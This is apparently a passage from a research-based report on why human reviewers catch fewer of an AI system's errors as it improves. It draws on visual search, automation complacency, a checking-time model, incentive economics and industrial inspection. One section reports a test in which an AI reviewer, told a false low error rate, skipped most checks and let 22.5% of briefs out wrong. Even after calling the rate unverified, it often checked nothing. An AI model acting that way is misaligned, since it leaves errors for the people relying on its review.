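Quitting the search early does not seem to be the only reason people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment in which Wolfe's group gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. People slowed down but still missed many targets, though Fleck and Mitroff suggest that some may have waited before starting to search. The group tried seven changes, including forced slowing, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the catch rate.

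### Pressing the wrong button

Fleck and Mitroff proposed that many misses are slips. Someone who has answered "nothing here" a hundred times in a row may press that button again just as they notice the target. They can correct the mistake immediately, unlike someone who never saw the target.

In one experiment, 20 young adults each searched 1,400 pictures without feedback. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 2%, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% without the key and from 4% to 10% with it. The group with the key initially missed 27% of the rare targets but corrected nearly two thirds of those misses.

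The timing of the answers supports this explanation. People without the key answered about a quarter of a second faster in the trials before a miss than in the trials before a catch. After a miss, they slowed down by 161 milliseconds even though nobody had told them about the mistake, so some of them had evidently noticed it.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect misses when people can correct their answers. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten people. The rise in misses from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but a group that small could easily fail to show a real effect.

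Their data also show how hard it is to identify a cause from d′. Their pooled miss and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalence levels, as they would if people had only become stricter about reporting a target. Yet people with the correction key corrected most of their misses, so a stricter judgement can't have been the main cause. Few people would mistake a bird or a piece of fruit for a tool, so the false alarms may have been slips too, and a habit of pressing "nothing here" would have made those slips rarer. The d′ for the rarest targets also depends on only about six false alarms among 9,800 pictures. If reviewers' d′ stays constant after an upgrade, their organisation should therefore still check whether they are rushing.

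In harder searches, a correction key helps much less. In a study using realistic X-rays of luggage, people still missed a larger share of weapons when weapons were rare, even though they could correct their answers. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, slowed people down by splitting up the search and also let them correct their answers, but errors stayed high. This makes sense if people in hard searches often don't look at the target or don't recognise it.

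Slips are most likely when a reviewer makes many quick decisions by pressing the same button repeatedly. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per picture on average. Someone who spends half an hour on a contract will occasionally press the wrong button, but this probably explains few of the errors they miss. An organisation can test for slips by letting reviewers undo their last decision and counting how often they do so to send back something they had approved.

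### Decline over a long watch

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a plain dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

The vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect are easy to confuse because long, dull watches usually have few signals. The vigilance decrement depends on how long the person has been working. Even if the error rate stays the same, the catch rate falls during the shift, and a break can restore it. The low-prevalence effect, by contrast, should appear even when a reviewer is fresh.

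Tiredness cannot explain all of the misses in the search experiments. Fleck and Mitroff showed the rare targets first to half of their participants and last to the other half, and the order made no systematic difference. In Wolfe and Van Wert's second experiment, miss rates rose as targets became rarer and fell as they became more common, whereas tiredness alone would have made people keep getting worse.

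In vigilance tasks, too, people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer, according to studies from the 1960s onwards cited by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those tasks are brief, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A clerk whose mind wanders while checking a draft can read it again, but a person watching an AI system act in real time can't go back, much like Mackworth's volunteers.

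### When rarity makes people less strict

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found the opposite effect. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who saw a constant share of blue dots did not change their answers.

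The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they instructed and paid people to stay consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common. The effect also appeared in more complicated judgements. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another study, people acted as an ethics board and judged 240 written research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

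This would mean that reviewers send back more of the drafts they doubt as the AI system improves. They would catch a larger share of the errors, at least those that are a matter of degree, but they would also raise more false alarms.

Lyu and colleagues, who included Levari and Wolfe, suspected that feedback explained the difference between the two sets of results. Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right, while people in many of the search experiments did. The researchers therefore had people judge blue and purple dots with feedback after every answer and without any feedback. In both conditions, the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. The drop made the 51 people whose data they analysed stricter about calling a dot blue when they received feedback and less strict when they did not. Their ability to tell the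 colours apart hardly changed in either condition.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with and without feedback both try to keep their behaviour steady but use different information to do so. Someone without feedback may notice that they are saying "blue" less often and start saying it more. Someone with feedback can see their mistakes, which are mostly false alarms when targets are rare. The reviewer from the last section, who has a d′ of 2 and keeps the cutoff at the midpoint, makes as many misses as false alarms at a 50% error rate. At a 1% error rate, about 99% of that reviewer's mistakes are false alarms, so nearly every correction is a reason to object less.

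A repeat of the experiment used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. People again became stricter when they got feedback. Those who started without feedback became less strict, but those who had just finished the version with feedback kept their strict criterion after the feedback stopped. If the same thing happens at work, a reviewer who trains on examples with answers may keep the resulting criterion in a job that doesn't provide answers.

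*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes one influential explanation for why people widen a category as it becomes rarer, which is that they judge each item against others they have seen recently. After many purple dots, a dot halfway between the colours looks fairly blue. The effect is not universal, since Albrecht and Spektor also cite studies in which people widened the category when judging women's body sizes but not men's. They trained a small neural network on categories whose frequencies changed, and it did not widen the rarer one. It identified only 61% of the items in the rarer category but nearly all of those in the common one. Because the network learned from correct labels, it may be a better comparison for people who receive feedback than for Levari's participants.

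### Feedback in visual search

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested whether feedback has the same influence when people search a crowded picture as when they judge one dot at a time. People looked for a letter T among Ls, which appeared in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets at the lower prevalence and gave up sooner. Among the 98 who received none, lower prevalence increased false alarms but had no reliable effect on misses or search times. This is a conference abstract, and 20% isn't very rare, so the study doesn't show what happens at 1%.

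The meta-analysis by Caruso, Cox and colleagues also found that feedback after every trial made the shift in people's criterion at low prevalence 0.97 standard deviations larger. The average shift across all the studies was 1.8 standard deviations, so people who received no feedback also seem to have become stricter, though by less. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments in which people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells and became stricter only if they received feedback. Without feedback, their criterion did not reliably move either way.

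Fleck and Mitroff's result seems to conflict with this, because their participants received no feedback but still missed 31% of the rare targets. One likely reason is that slips can happen without any change of criterion. Another is that the participants knew targets were rare, because they read this in a message before every 200 pictures. Feedback may make people stricter partly by showing them how rare targets are. If so, anything else that convinces them targets are rare could have a similar effect.

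### What an AI reviewer gets to know

Many people who review AI output find out about their mistakes late or never, which makes them similar to the people without feedback, whose catch rate held steady when errors became rare. The payments clerk's catch rate would probably still fall.

The clerk soon hears about false alarms but seldom or never about misses. If Lyu and colleagues' explanation is right, this should make the clerk at least as reluctant to object as full feedback would, because nearly all the mistakes the clerk learns about are false alarms, which are reasons to object less.

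Giving people feedback only on their false alarms should make them object less, but this is a prediction, because none of the experiments described here gave such feedback. Some indirect evidence comes from the reverse case. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram search in which researchers exaggerated people's misses in the feedback, and people became too ready to report cancer.

A programmer who accepts AI-written code and immediately runs automatic tests soon learns about many of the errors they overlooked. This is close to the laboratory condition with full feedback, so the programmer may become stricter about what counts as a bug as the code improves. A person who checks AI summaries that nobody else reads gets no feedback and may start objecting to trivial wording as serious errors disappear. A high rate of objections from that person would be weak evidence that they still catch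 the serious errors.

Many organisations give staff a monthly quality report instead of immediate feedback. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from feedback that summarised a whole block of trials, but all their evidence on this came from one publication.

The categories that widened in the experiments were vague, such as "blue" or "unethical". An account number either matches the invoice or doesn't, so a clerk has little room to widen the category of wrong numbers, and a lack of feedback can't raise the catch rate for them much. It could raise the rate more for errors of tone, relevance or emphasis.

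### From pictures to text, code and figures

Early quitting probably carries over most easily from searching bags to reviewing drafts, since a clerk can skip part of a draft just as a searcher can skip the corner of a bag. If a clerk spends less time on approved drafts after an AI upgrade, and the drafts are just as long as before, early quitting is a plausible cause. Practice would also make the clerk faster, though.

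The criterion is harder to apply to AI errors, because a weapon in an X-ray is visible to anyone who looks in the right place and knows its shape, while a wrong figure in a report may look exactly like a correct one until the reviewer recalculates it. In code, the error may be a missing check, which leaves nothing on the screen to see. Unless the reviewer does the calculation or thinks of the check, d′ for such errors is zero.

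Long documents also lack the separate trials of a laboratory search. People who must answer yes or no for each picture may guess based on how common targets are. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watched for targets without making a decision on each display, and the target rate did not affect false alarms. The researchers suggest that people rarely guess this way when they don't have to answer. A reviewer who marks problems while reading a 40-page report may therefore respond to rarity differently from one who approves or rejects drafts one by one.

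The ethics-board study by Levari and colleagues shows that rarity can change people's judgements of written material. Its participants received no feedback, and they judged whether short proposals were acceptable rather than looking for factual errors that another person could verify. An organisation therefore can't use the results to estimate how many wrong figures or faulty lines of code its reviewers will miss.

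The people in these experiments also weren't shown a machine's answer. The payments clerk starts from a draft by a system that is nearly always right, and trusting that system can lower the catch rate even if the clerk is good at finding rare errors when working alone.

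## Allowing for less checking of a reliable machine

A reviewer can't catch an error in a part of the work they didn't examine. People monitoring a machine may examine its work less when it has been reliable. Researchers call this automation complacency.

### Watching a machine while doing other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer over four half-hour sessions. They kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunction the system missed.

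*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 participants in more detail. The screen showed four gauges, and 16 times in every ten minutes a pointer drifted from the centre of its gauge. The automation usually detected the drift, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed the drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

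For some participants, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 (56%) for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The constant and alternating groups therefore had about the same number of failures to find overall.

The people whose automation varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of its failures, while those whose automation stayed constant caught far fewer. The gap was statistically significant in every one of the 12 ten-minute blocks except the first. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group, even though both had detected malfunctions well by hand during training.

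The researchers had predicted this difference, reasoning that people form an opinion of a device when they first use it and stop revising that opinion if the device keeps behaving the same way. An AI system that works equally well every day between updates is more like the constant automation than the varying kind.

But within the constant-reliability group, people who had two failures to find every ten minutes caught about the same share as people who had seven, so this experiment does not show that people catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer. With only 24 participants split among four conditions, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. If the catch rate was the same at both levels, people using the more reliable automation missed less than a third as many malfunctions.

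Having other work to do also affected how well people monitored. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. In the version with 24 people, the researchers had told participants to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks while supervising the automation. A clerk who approves payments between phone calls is in a similar position, and has more reason to look away than someone who only reviews drafts. A catch rate measured in a quiet test room may therefore be too high for a busy office.

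The catch rate also depended on which task people supervised. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, the researchers automated one of the three tasks, made the automation occasionally perform it slightly wrong, and asked participants afterwards to report these deviations. People reported 50% of the deviations in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management, the most complex task. Only six people supervised each task, and they reported from memory.

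Experience may not help much. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem.

Even the better automation in these experiments failed 12 times an hour. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues suggested that complacency could also be a problem with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) later examined reliability together with the complexity of the monitoring, people's trust in the system and their experience with it.

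### How long it makes sense to keep looking

In Lijo's model of checking, a worker can sensibly check a better system less. The model's formulas give a standard for how much checking is enough.

The model treats checking as a search. If a draft contains a fault, the worker has the same chance of finding it in each minute of looking, and finds it after κ minutes on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then

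1 − e^(−V/κ).

After κ minutes the worker has found 63% of the faults, after 2κ minutes 86%, and after 3κ minutes 95%. Each additional κ minutes of checking finds 63% of the remaining faults, so the number found falls each time. Lijo took this formula from Bernard Koopman, who developed a theory of search for the US Navy in the 1940s.

Let q be the error rate. After V minutes, the chance that a draft is wrong and the worker hasn't found the fault is q × e^(−V/κ). Another minute of looking finds such a fault with a probability of about 1/κ. Finding it saves c − R minutes, which is the time somebody would lose later minus the time needed to repair it now. The worker should stop when one more minute of looking is expected to save exactly one minute, which happens when

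q × e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R).

The left side of this equation is the escape rate, the share of drafts that still have an undiscovered fault when the worker stops checking. The right side is the threshold at which further checking is no longer worthwhile, and it does not include the AI's error rate. So the escape rate of a worker who knows the error rate stays the same as the system improves.

The equation also gives the best checking time:

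V = κ × ln(error rate ÷ threshold).

If the error rate is below the threshold, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile, so the best checking time is zero. Above the threshold, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate. Each tenfold drop in the error rate shortens it by 2.3κ minutes per draft, whether errors fall from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%, as long as the rate stays above the threshold.

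### The payments clerk with a stopwatch

Suppose the payments clerk takes four minutes on average to find a fault, a repair takes ten minutes, and recovering a wrong payment takes somebody 810 minutes. The threshold is 4 ÷ (810 − 10), or 0.5%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the clerk believes the system makes a tenth as many errors as it actually does.

| Error rate | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Escapes per 10,000 drafts | Escapes if the clerk believes a tenth of the error rate |
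|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.0 minutes | 95% | 50 | 500 |
| 5% | 9.2 minutes | 90% | 50 | 500 |
| 1% | 2.8 minutes | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1% | none | 0% | 10 | 10 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, so the number of bad payments per 10,000 drafts stays at 50. But the company spends about 460 hours checking those drafts instead of 1,530.

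Signal detection theory predicted a drop only to 78%, because it assumed the clerk examined every draft as thoroughly as before. Shorter checks can explain the rest of the drop, and they too can be sensible.

In this model, the company can reduce escapes without changing the AI system by making faults quicker to find. If showing the invoice next to the draft let the clerk find faults in two minutes instead of four, the threshold would halve, and so would the number of bad payments at any error rate above 0.5%.

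The formula can also forecast how a change in review time will affect the catch rate. A clerk who spends 9.2 minutes per draft and misses 10% of errors has a κ of 9.2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.10), or four minutes. If the clerk's average time drops to five minutes after an upgrade, the predicted catch rate is 1 − e^(−5/4), or 71%. Review software often records the time already, so the forecast takes little extra work. It will be too low if the clerk has become faster at checking, and too high if the remaining errors are harder to find.

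### Which assumptions the constant escape rate needs

The escape rate stays exactly constant only if the chance of finding a fault is the same in every minute of looking. When Lijo tried detection curves in which that chance rises or falls during the search, the escape rate drifted and the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate.

The formula may not fit a short check. Once a clerk has compared the sum and the account number with the invoice, there may be nothing left to check, and the clerk may have caught every error. Under the formula, some errors always remain, however long the clerk looks.

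The model also assumes that each draft has at most one important fault, that repairs work and that the worker never raises a false alarm. The worker decides in advance how long to spend, then reads the whole draft. In visual search, by contrast, people have a quitting threshold that leads them to give up sooner when targets are rare, without having calculated whether that is worthwhile.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the worker cares about all the consequences of a mistake, including those for other people. If the clerk cared about only a tenth of the 810 minutes lost to a wrong payment, the clerk's threshold would be 5.6%. At a 5% error rate, this clerk would check nothing and let through 500 bad payments instead of 50.

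### Believing the system is better than it is

The worker must also know the error rate. Someone who believes it is a tenth of its true value stops checking too early, when the chance of a remaining fault is still ten times the threshold. In the table, a clerk who makes this mistake checks for 2.8 minutes instead of 12 when the error rate is 10%, so 500 bad payments go out instead of 50.

Escapes increase tenfold only if both the true error rate and the believed rate are high enough to justify checking. If the true rate is 1% and the clerk believes it is 0.1%, the clerk doesn't check at all. All 100 wrong drafts then escape, which is only twice as many as if the clerk knew the true rate.

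When both rates are above the threshold, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m wastes κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, net of the time saved on checking. For the payments clerk, underestimating it tenfold wastes 27 minutes per draft. Overestimating it tenfold wastes only about six, because the clerk merely checks too long. A reviewer who is unsure how reliable the system is should therefore lean towards assuming more errors. The prediction that too much trust makes work faster and worse, or at least no slower and no better, holds for any detection curve.

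Before the company could justify not checking drafts, it would need to examine about 600 of them thoroughly and find no errors. That result would give it 95% confidence that the error rate is below the clerk's threshold of 0.5%.

People do adjust their opinion of a system when they see it make mistakes, though perhaps not by enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as it had in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. But they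 may have expected less success because they had to write their own instructions for the tool. The experiment measured how much people valued the tool and did not involve checking its work.

### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo, an independent author who works on AI software, tested two of the model's predictions in the same October 2026 preprint. The reviewers were sessions of one AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers. Using AI reviewers let Lijo set the true error rate and tell the reviewer a different one.

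Each draft was a short brief with nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and could check the whole brief with nine lookups. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so checking everything was better than checking nothing only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

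When the stated error rate was true, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. In 96% of the reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in about three quarters of the reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked everything. Checking everything caught every planted error, so the escape rate fell to zero instead of levelling off above it.

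Partial checks would have been useful. In another part of the experiment, Lijo limited the number of lookups. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. If all nine lookups had contributed equally, the reviewer would have caught only about 11% with one.

Lijo tested the effect of too much trust with 40 drafts, 12 of which (30%) were wrong. The reviewer let no errors through when it was told the true error rate. When it was told that the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures on average, and nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. The catch rate therefore fell from 100% to 25%.

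Whenever the reviewing model looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the only errors it missed were those it had not looked for. Warning it to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

These results fit the prediction that too much trust leads to less checking and more missed errors, but they come from a single model whose instructions specified the costs. The data at low error rates were also too sparse to show how many errors get through.

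### Paying for attention

A clerk who won't have to recover a lost payment needs some other reason to spend nine minutes checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that giving people a reason to check becomes more expensive as AI systems improve, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) restate the argument and prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

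In one model, a company can't see how hard a worker tries, so it pays based on whether the finished work is correct. The worker can submit the AI's output unchanged and be right most of the time. Effort affects the result only when the AI is wrong, so the rarer its errors are, the less the worker's pay depends on effort.

Suppose a careful check catches 90% of errors, and the clerk will do one only for at least an extra 90 cents per draft. At a 5% error rate, checking raises the share of correct payments from 95% to 99.5%. The company can therefore get the clerk to check by paying a bonus of at least $20 per correct payment, because 4.5% of $20 is 90 cents. At a 1% error rate, checking adds only 0.9 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $100. The company pays nearly all of this money for drafts that were correct before the clerk saw them.

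If a wrong payment costs the company $10,000, its expected costs per draft are as follows.

| Error rate | Bonus needed | Bonus and losses with checking | Losses without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $70 | $500 |
| 1% | $100 | $110 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,001 | $10 |

With these two forms of pay, the company does better with a system that errs 5% of the time than with one that errs 1% of the time. The 5% system costs $70 per draft because the clerk will check its work at a reasonable price. With the 1% system, the cheapest choice is to stop checking, which costs $100 per draft. A system with a 0.1% error rate is best, since it makes so few mistakes that the company can do without the clerk. In this example, the company prefers the 5% system to the 1% system only if a wrong payment costs between about $4,000 and $20,000. Below that range, unchecked errors from the 1% system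 cost less than using the 5% system, and above it, paying someone to catch the 1% system's errors is worthwhile.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, lists similar options. A company might delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

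Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as one divided by the error rate. Under any more complicated rule based on accuracy, such as a prize for a perfect month, the payment needed still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but the proven minimum grows much more slowly. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, that minimum rises by half when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, while the minimum for proportional pay rises tenfold.

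These results depend on what the company can base its payments on. If the company could tell which drafts the clerk had rightly corrected, it could pay $100 for each one at a 1% error rate. The clerk would have the same incentive to check, but the company would pay only 90 cents per draft on average, because catches are rare. The company would have to verify each catch, and a clerk who dislikes irregular income might demand more. Yin and colleagues propose a related solution of planting errors and paying for catching them, so that the clerk's chance of a reward no longer depends on how often the AI is wrong.

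The model also rules out negative payments. At a 1% error rate, a company that could fine the clerk $100 for each missed error would create the same incentive without paying a large bonus on every correct draft. Few employers can impose such fines, but employers can dismiss people, and many reviewers would be ashamed to miss something serious. The model leaves out both motives, so real organisations may get more checking than their bonuses alone would produce.

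Other economists have reached similar conclusions from different assumptions. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a company choosing whether a person or an AI system should have the final say. If the company wants the person to put in effort, it is more likely to let the person decide and to invest less in making the AI reliable. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* attributes this to people paying more attention when the decision is theirs. A clerk who only confirms the system's decisions would have less reason to study them than one who makes the decision with the system's help.

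Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also starts from a model in which people try less hard as AI gets better, so a worse AI system can lead to better joint results. To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm.

### Fact-checkers who tried less but still disagreed

Less effort doesn't always do much damage, and people who try less may still disagree with the machine too often. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted the design to compare participants' accuracy with that of the AI alone.

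People put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the incentive models predict. But the researchers estimated that this weakened the participants' own evidence only slightly. Under some of the earlier models, it is best to hide the AI's estimates so that people try harder, but the effect was too small to justify that.

When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had always followed it, because they wrongly overrode it (a false alarm, in the payments clerk example) more often than they rightly corrected it (a catch). A complacent reviewer would tend to make the opposite mistake and accept too much.

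Agarwal and colleagues traced this mainly to overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but trusted their own judgement too much. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from combining the two badly.

The experiment doesn't give a catch rate, and people could have caught many of the AI's errors while also raising too many false alarms. It also differs from the clerk's job because the fact-checkers saw how confident the AI was about each statement, so they could focus on the doubtful ones. The clerk sees 10,000 drafts that look equally certain, and can save effort only by checking all of them less or by guessing which ones to skip.

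For an organisation that mainly wants correct answers, the best arrangement in the experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the others to people. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers estimated from their results that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people would still receive a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than with GPT-4o. The answers would be barely more accurate than if the AI decided every case.

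## Comparing with factory inspection and baggage screening

Factory inspectors and airport screeners do much the same job as the payments clerk. They look at one item after another, nearly all of them fine, and pull out the bad ones. An organisation that hasn't measured its own reviewers could use a catch rate from studies of these jobs, but only if it knows the conditions under which it was measured.

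### Borrowing a catch rate

A catch rate borrowed from another study should be recorded with the share of items that were defective, the false alarm rate, the feedback the inspectors got and the time they spent on each item. Many published figures omit most of these details. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives a typical error rate for human inspectors of 20% to 30%, a figure from 1975. That figure covers many products and doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so it can't predict how any particular inspector will perform.

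Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in which 82 inspectors checked 140 parts for nuclear weapons. They caught 85% of the defective parts, compared with an industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well inspectors distinguish defective parts from good ones, of about 1.4.

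If the payments clerk performed like the inspectors and 1% of drafts contained errors, 10,000 drafts would produce 85 catches and 3,465 false alarms, which few accounts departments would tolerate. With the same d′ and a false alarm rate of 2%, the clerk would catch only 26% of the errors. The defect rate also matters, and it was almost certainly above 1% in the inspection task, because the inspectors were looking for eight kinds of defect in 140 parts.

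Time per item has a large effect on what inspectors reject. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) compares seven studies and finds similar results whatever the product. Embrey's doctoral thesis, *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (1976), reviews the early research and summarises the pattern: inspectors who had longer to look at each item rejected more of the faulty ones, but also more of the good ones.

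Colin Drury, who made the comparison, explained this with a model in which the inspector searches until something looks wrong or time runs out, and if something looks wrong, decides whether it is a defect. A hurried inspector sees fewer real faults and fewer harmless marks that could be mistaken for faults, so catches and false alarms both fall. Both also fall when an inspector becomes less willing to call something a defect because defects are rare. Someone who compares a slow inspection of goods with many defects to a fast inspection of goods with few may therefore mistake an effect of speed for an effect of rarity.

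### Television tubes, screws and ball bearings

Drury and Addison (1973), in *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density*, analysed ten months of records from a group of inspectors at a glassworks. According to Embrey, the products were colour television tubes. The inspectors checked every tube, and special examiners rechecked samples of what the inspectors had accepted and rejected. After 12 weeks, the company moved the examiners closer to the inspectors, who then got feedback much sooner. The share of faults the inspectors missed fell by half.

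The group also caught a smaller share of the faults when the incoming glass was better. Drury and Addison concluded that the inspectors were trying to keep the share of faulty glass leaving the factory constant. If they succeeded, their catch rate would fall as the payments clerk's did in Lijo's model, from 90% at a 5% error rate to 50% at 1%. The clerk was saving time, but the inspectors may have been responding to their managers, who judged them partly on how much faulty glass got through. They had reason to look harder or reject more when the glass was bad, and could relax when it was good. A company that sets the people reviewing its AI's output a target for how many errors get through might also see their catch rate fall when errors are rarer.

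Embrey points out that another explanation fits as well. Signal detection theory predicts that someone who gives fixed weights to misses and false alarms will shift their criterion in proportion to the odds against a fault. The inspectors did this only once they had fast feedback. The records also pool the whole group, so a few inspectors could have done much worse than the rest without it showing.

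In a study Embrey also reviews, Harris (1968) gave each of four groups of inspectors items with a different defect rate. The groups with rarer defects caught a smaller share of them. Baker and Schuck later calculated from the same data that d′ did not differ reliably between the groups, and said Harris was wrong that accuracy declined. Embrey thought each was right by their own measure, but noted that Baker and Schuck had not checked whether their version of signal detection theory fitted the data. For predicting how many errors will get through, Harris's measure, the share of defects caught, is the relevant one, because a faulty part does the same damage whether the inspector failed to recognise it or had become reluctant to report it.

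Other studies found the effect only under some conditions. Fox and Haslegrave (1969) had people inspect screws in a factory. When the screws lay still, the share of defects caught rose linearly with the defect rate. When the screws moved past on a conveyor belt at 52 feet a minute, the defect rate made no significant difference. Embrey suspected that the belt's speed masked the effect. But in Sosnowy's (1967) simulated inspection of ball bearings, the defect rate mattered only at a high speed of 240 items a minute, so speed alone doesn't predict when the share caught will fall.

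In a study by Wallack and Adams (1969), seven inspectors looked for damaged wires in batches with defect rates of 5%, 15%, 25% or 35%. Their criteria for calling a wire damaged did not follow the defect rate, and were furthest from optimal at 5%. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because the inspectors had trained on batches with 15% to 80% defects, so they had no practice at 5%, and their rewards and penalties were only points on paper.

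None of these comparisons includes defect rates far below the error rates at which a company would start to trust an AI system. The lowest rate Wallack and Adams tested was 5%. A later study by Zunzanyika and Drury used rates of 10% to 30% and found that both d′ and the criterion changed with the defect rate. See, Drury and colleagues say that human detection becomes ineffective in factories where one item in a million is defective, so manufacturers there monitor the production process instead. If the average size of a part has shifted, they can infer that defects have become more likely before anyone has found one.

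### When a second inspector follows the first

Defects are rarer in a second inspection than in the first, because the first removes some of them. Embrey cites an example from Belbin (1957) in which a first inspection of ball bearings found 63% of the defects and a second found a further 16%. Of every 100 defects, 37 remained after the first inspection, and the second caught 16 of those, or 43%. If the second had also caught 63% of the defects it was given, the two together would have found 86% instead of 79%.

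*Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* describes a fault rate effect, in which detection declines with each successive stage of reinspection. Rarity is only one possible cause. The first inspection presumably removed the defects that were easiest to find, and if the same people did both inspections, they may have missed the same defects twice. When a company puts an automatic check between its AI system and the clerk, the check presumably also removes the easiest errors and leaves the clerk the harder ones, so multiplying their separately measured miss rates will make the arrangement look safer than it is.

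### Estimating the catch rate from two samples

Drury and Addison did not know how many faulty tubes came down the line, so they worked it out from the share of tubes that inspectors accepted and examiners' samples of the accepted and rejected tubes. The same method works for the payments clerk, who sends back 640 drafts and approves 9,360 when the error rate is 5%. Suppose auditors sample both groups and find errors in 70% of the returned drafts and 0.53% of the approved ones. The clerk then caught about 450 errors and missed about 50, a catch rate of 90%.

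The sample of approved drafts is the weak point. Auditors who check 300 should expect to find one or two errors. About one time in five they will find none and conclude that the clerk caught every error. They may also miss errors. Embrey thought the glass examiners were probably under the same pressures as the inspectors they checked, including changes in what customers would accept.

### Trained screeners at airports

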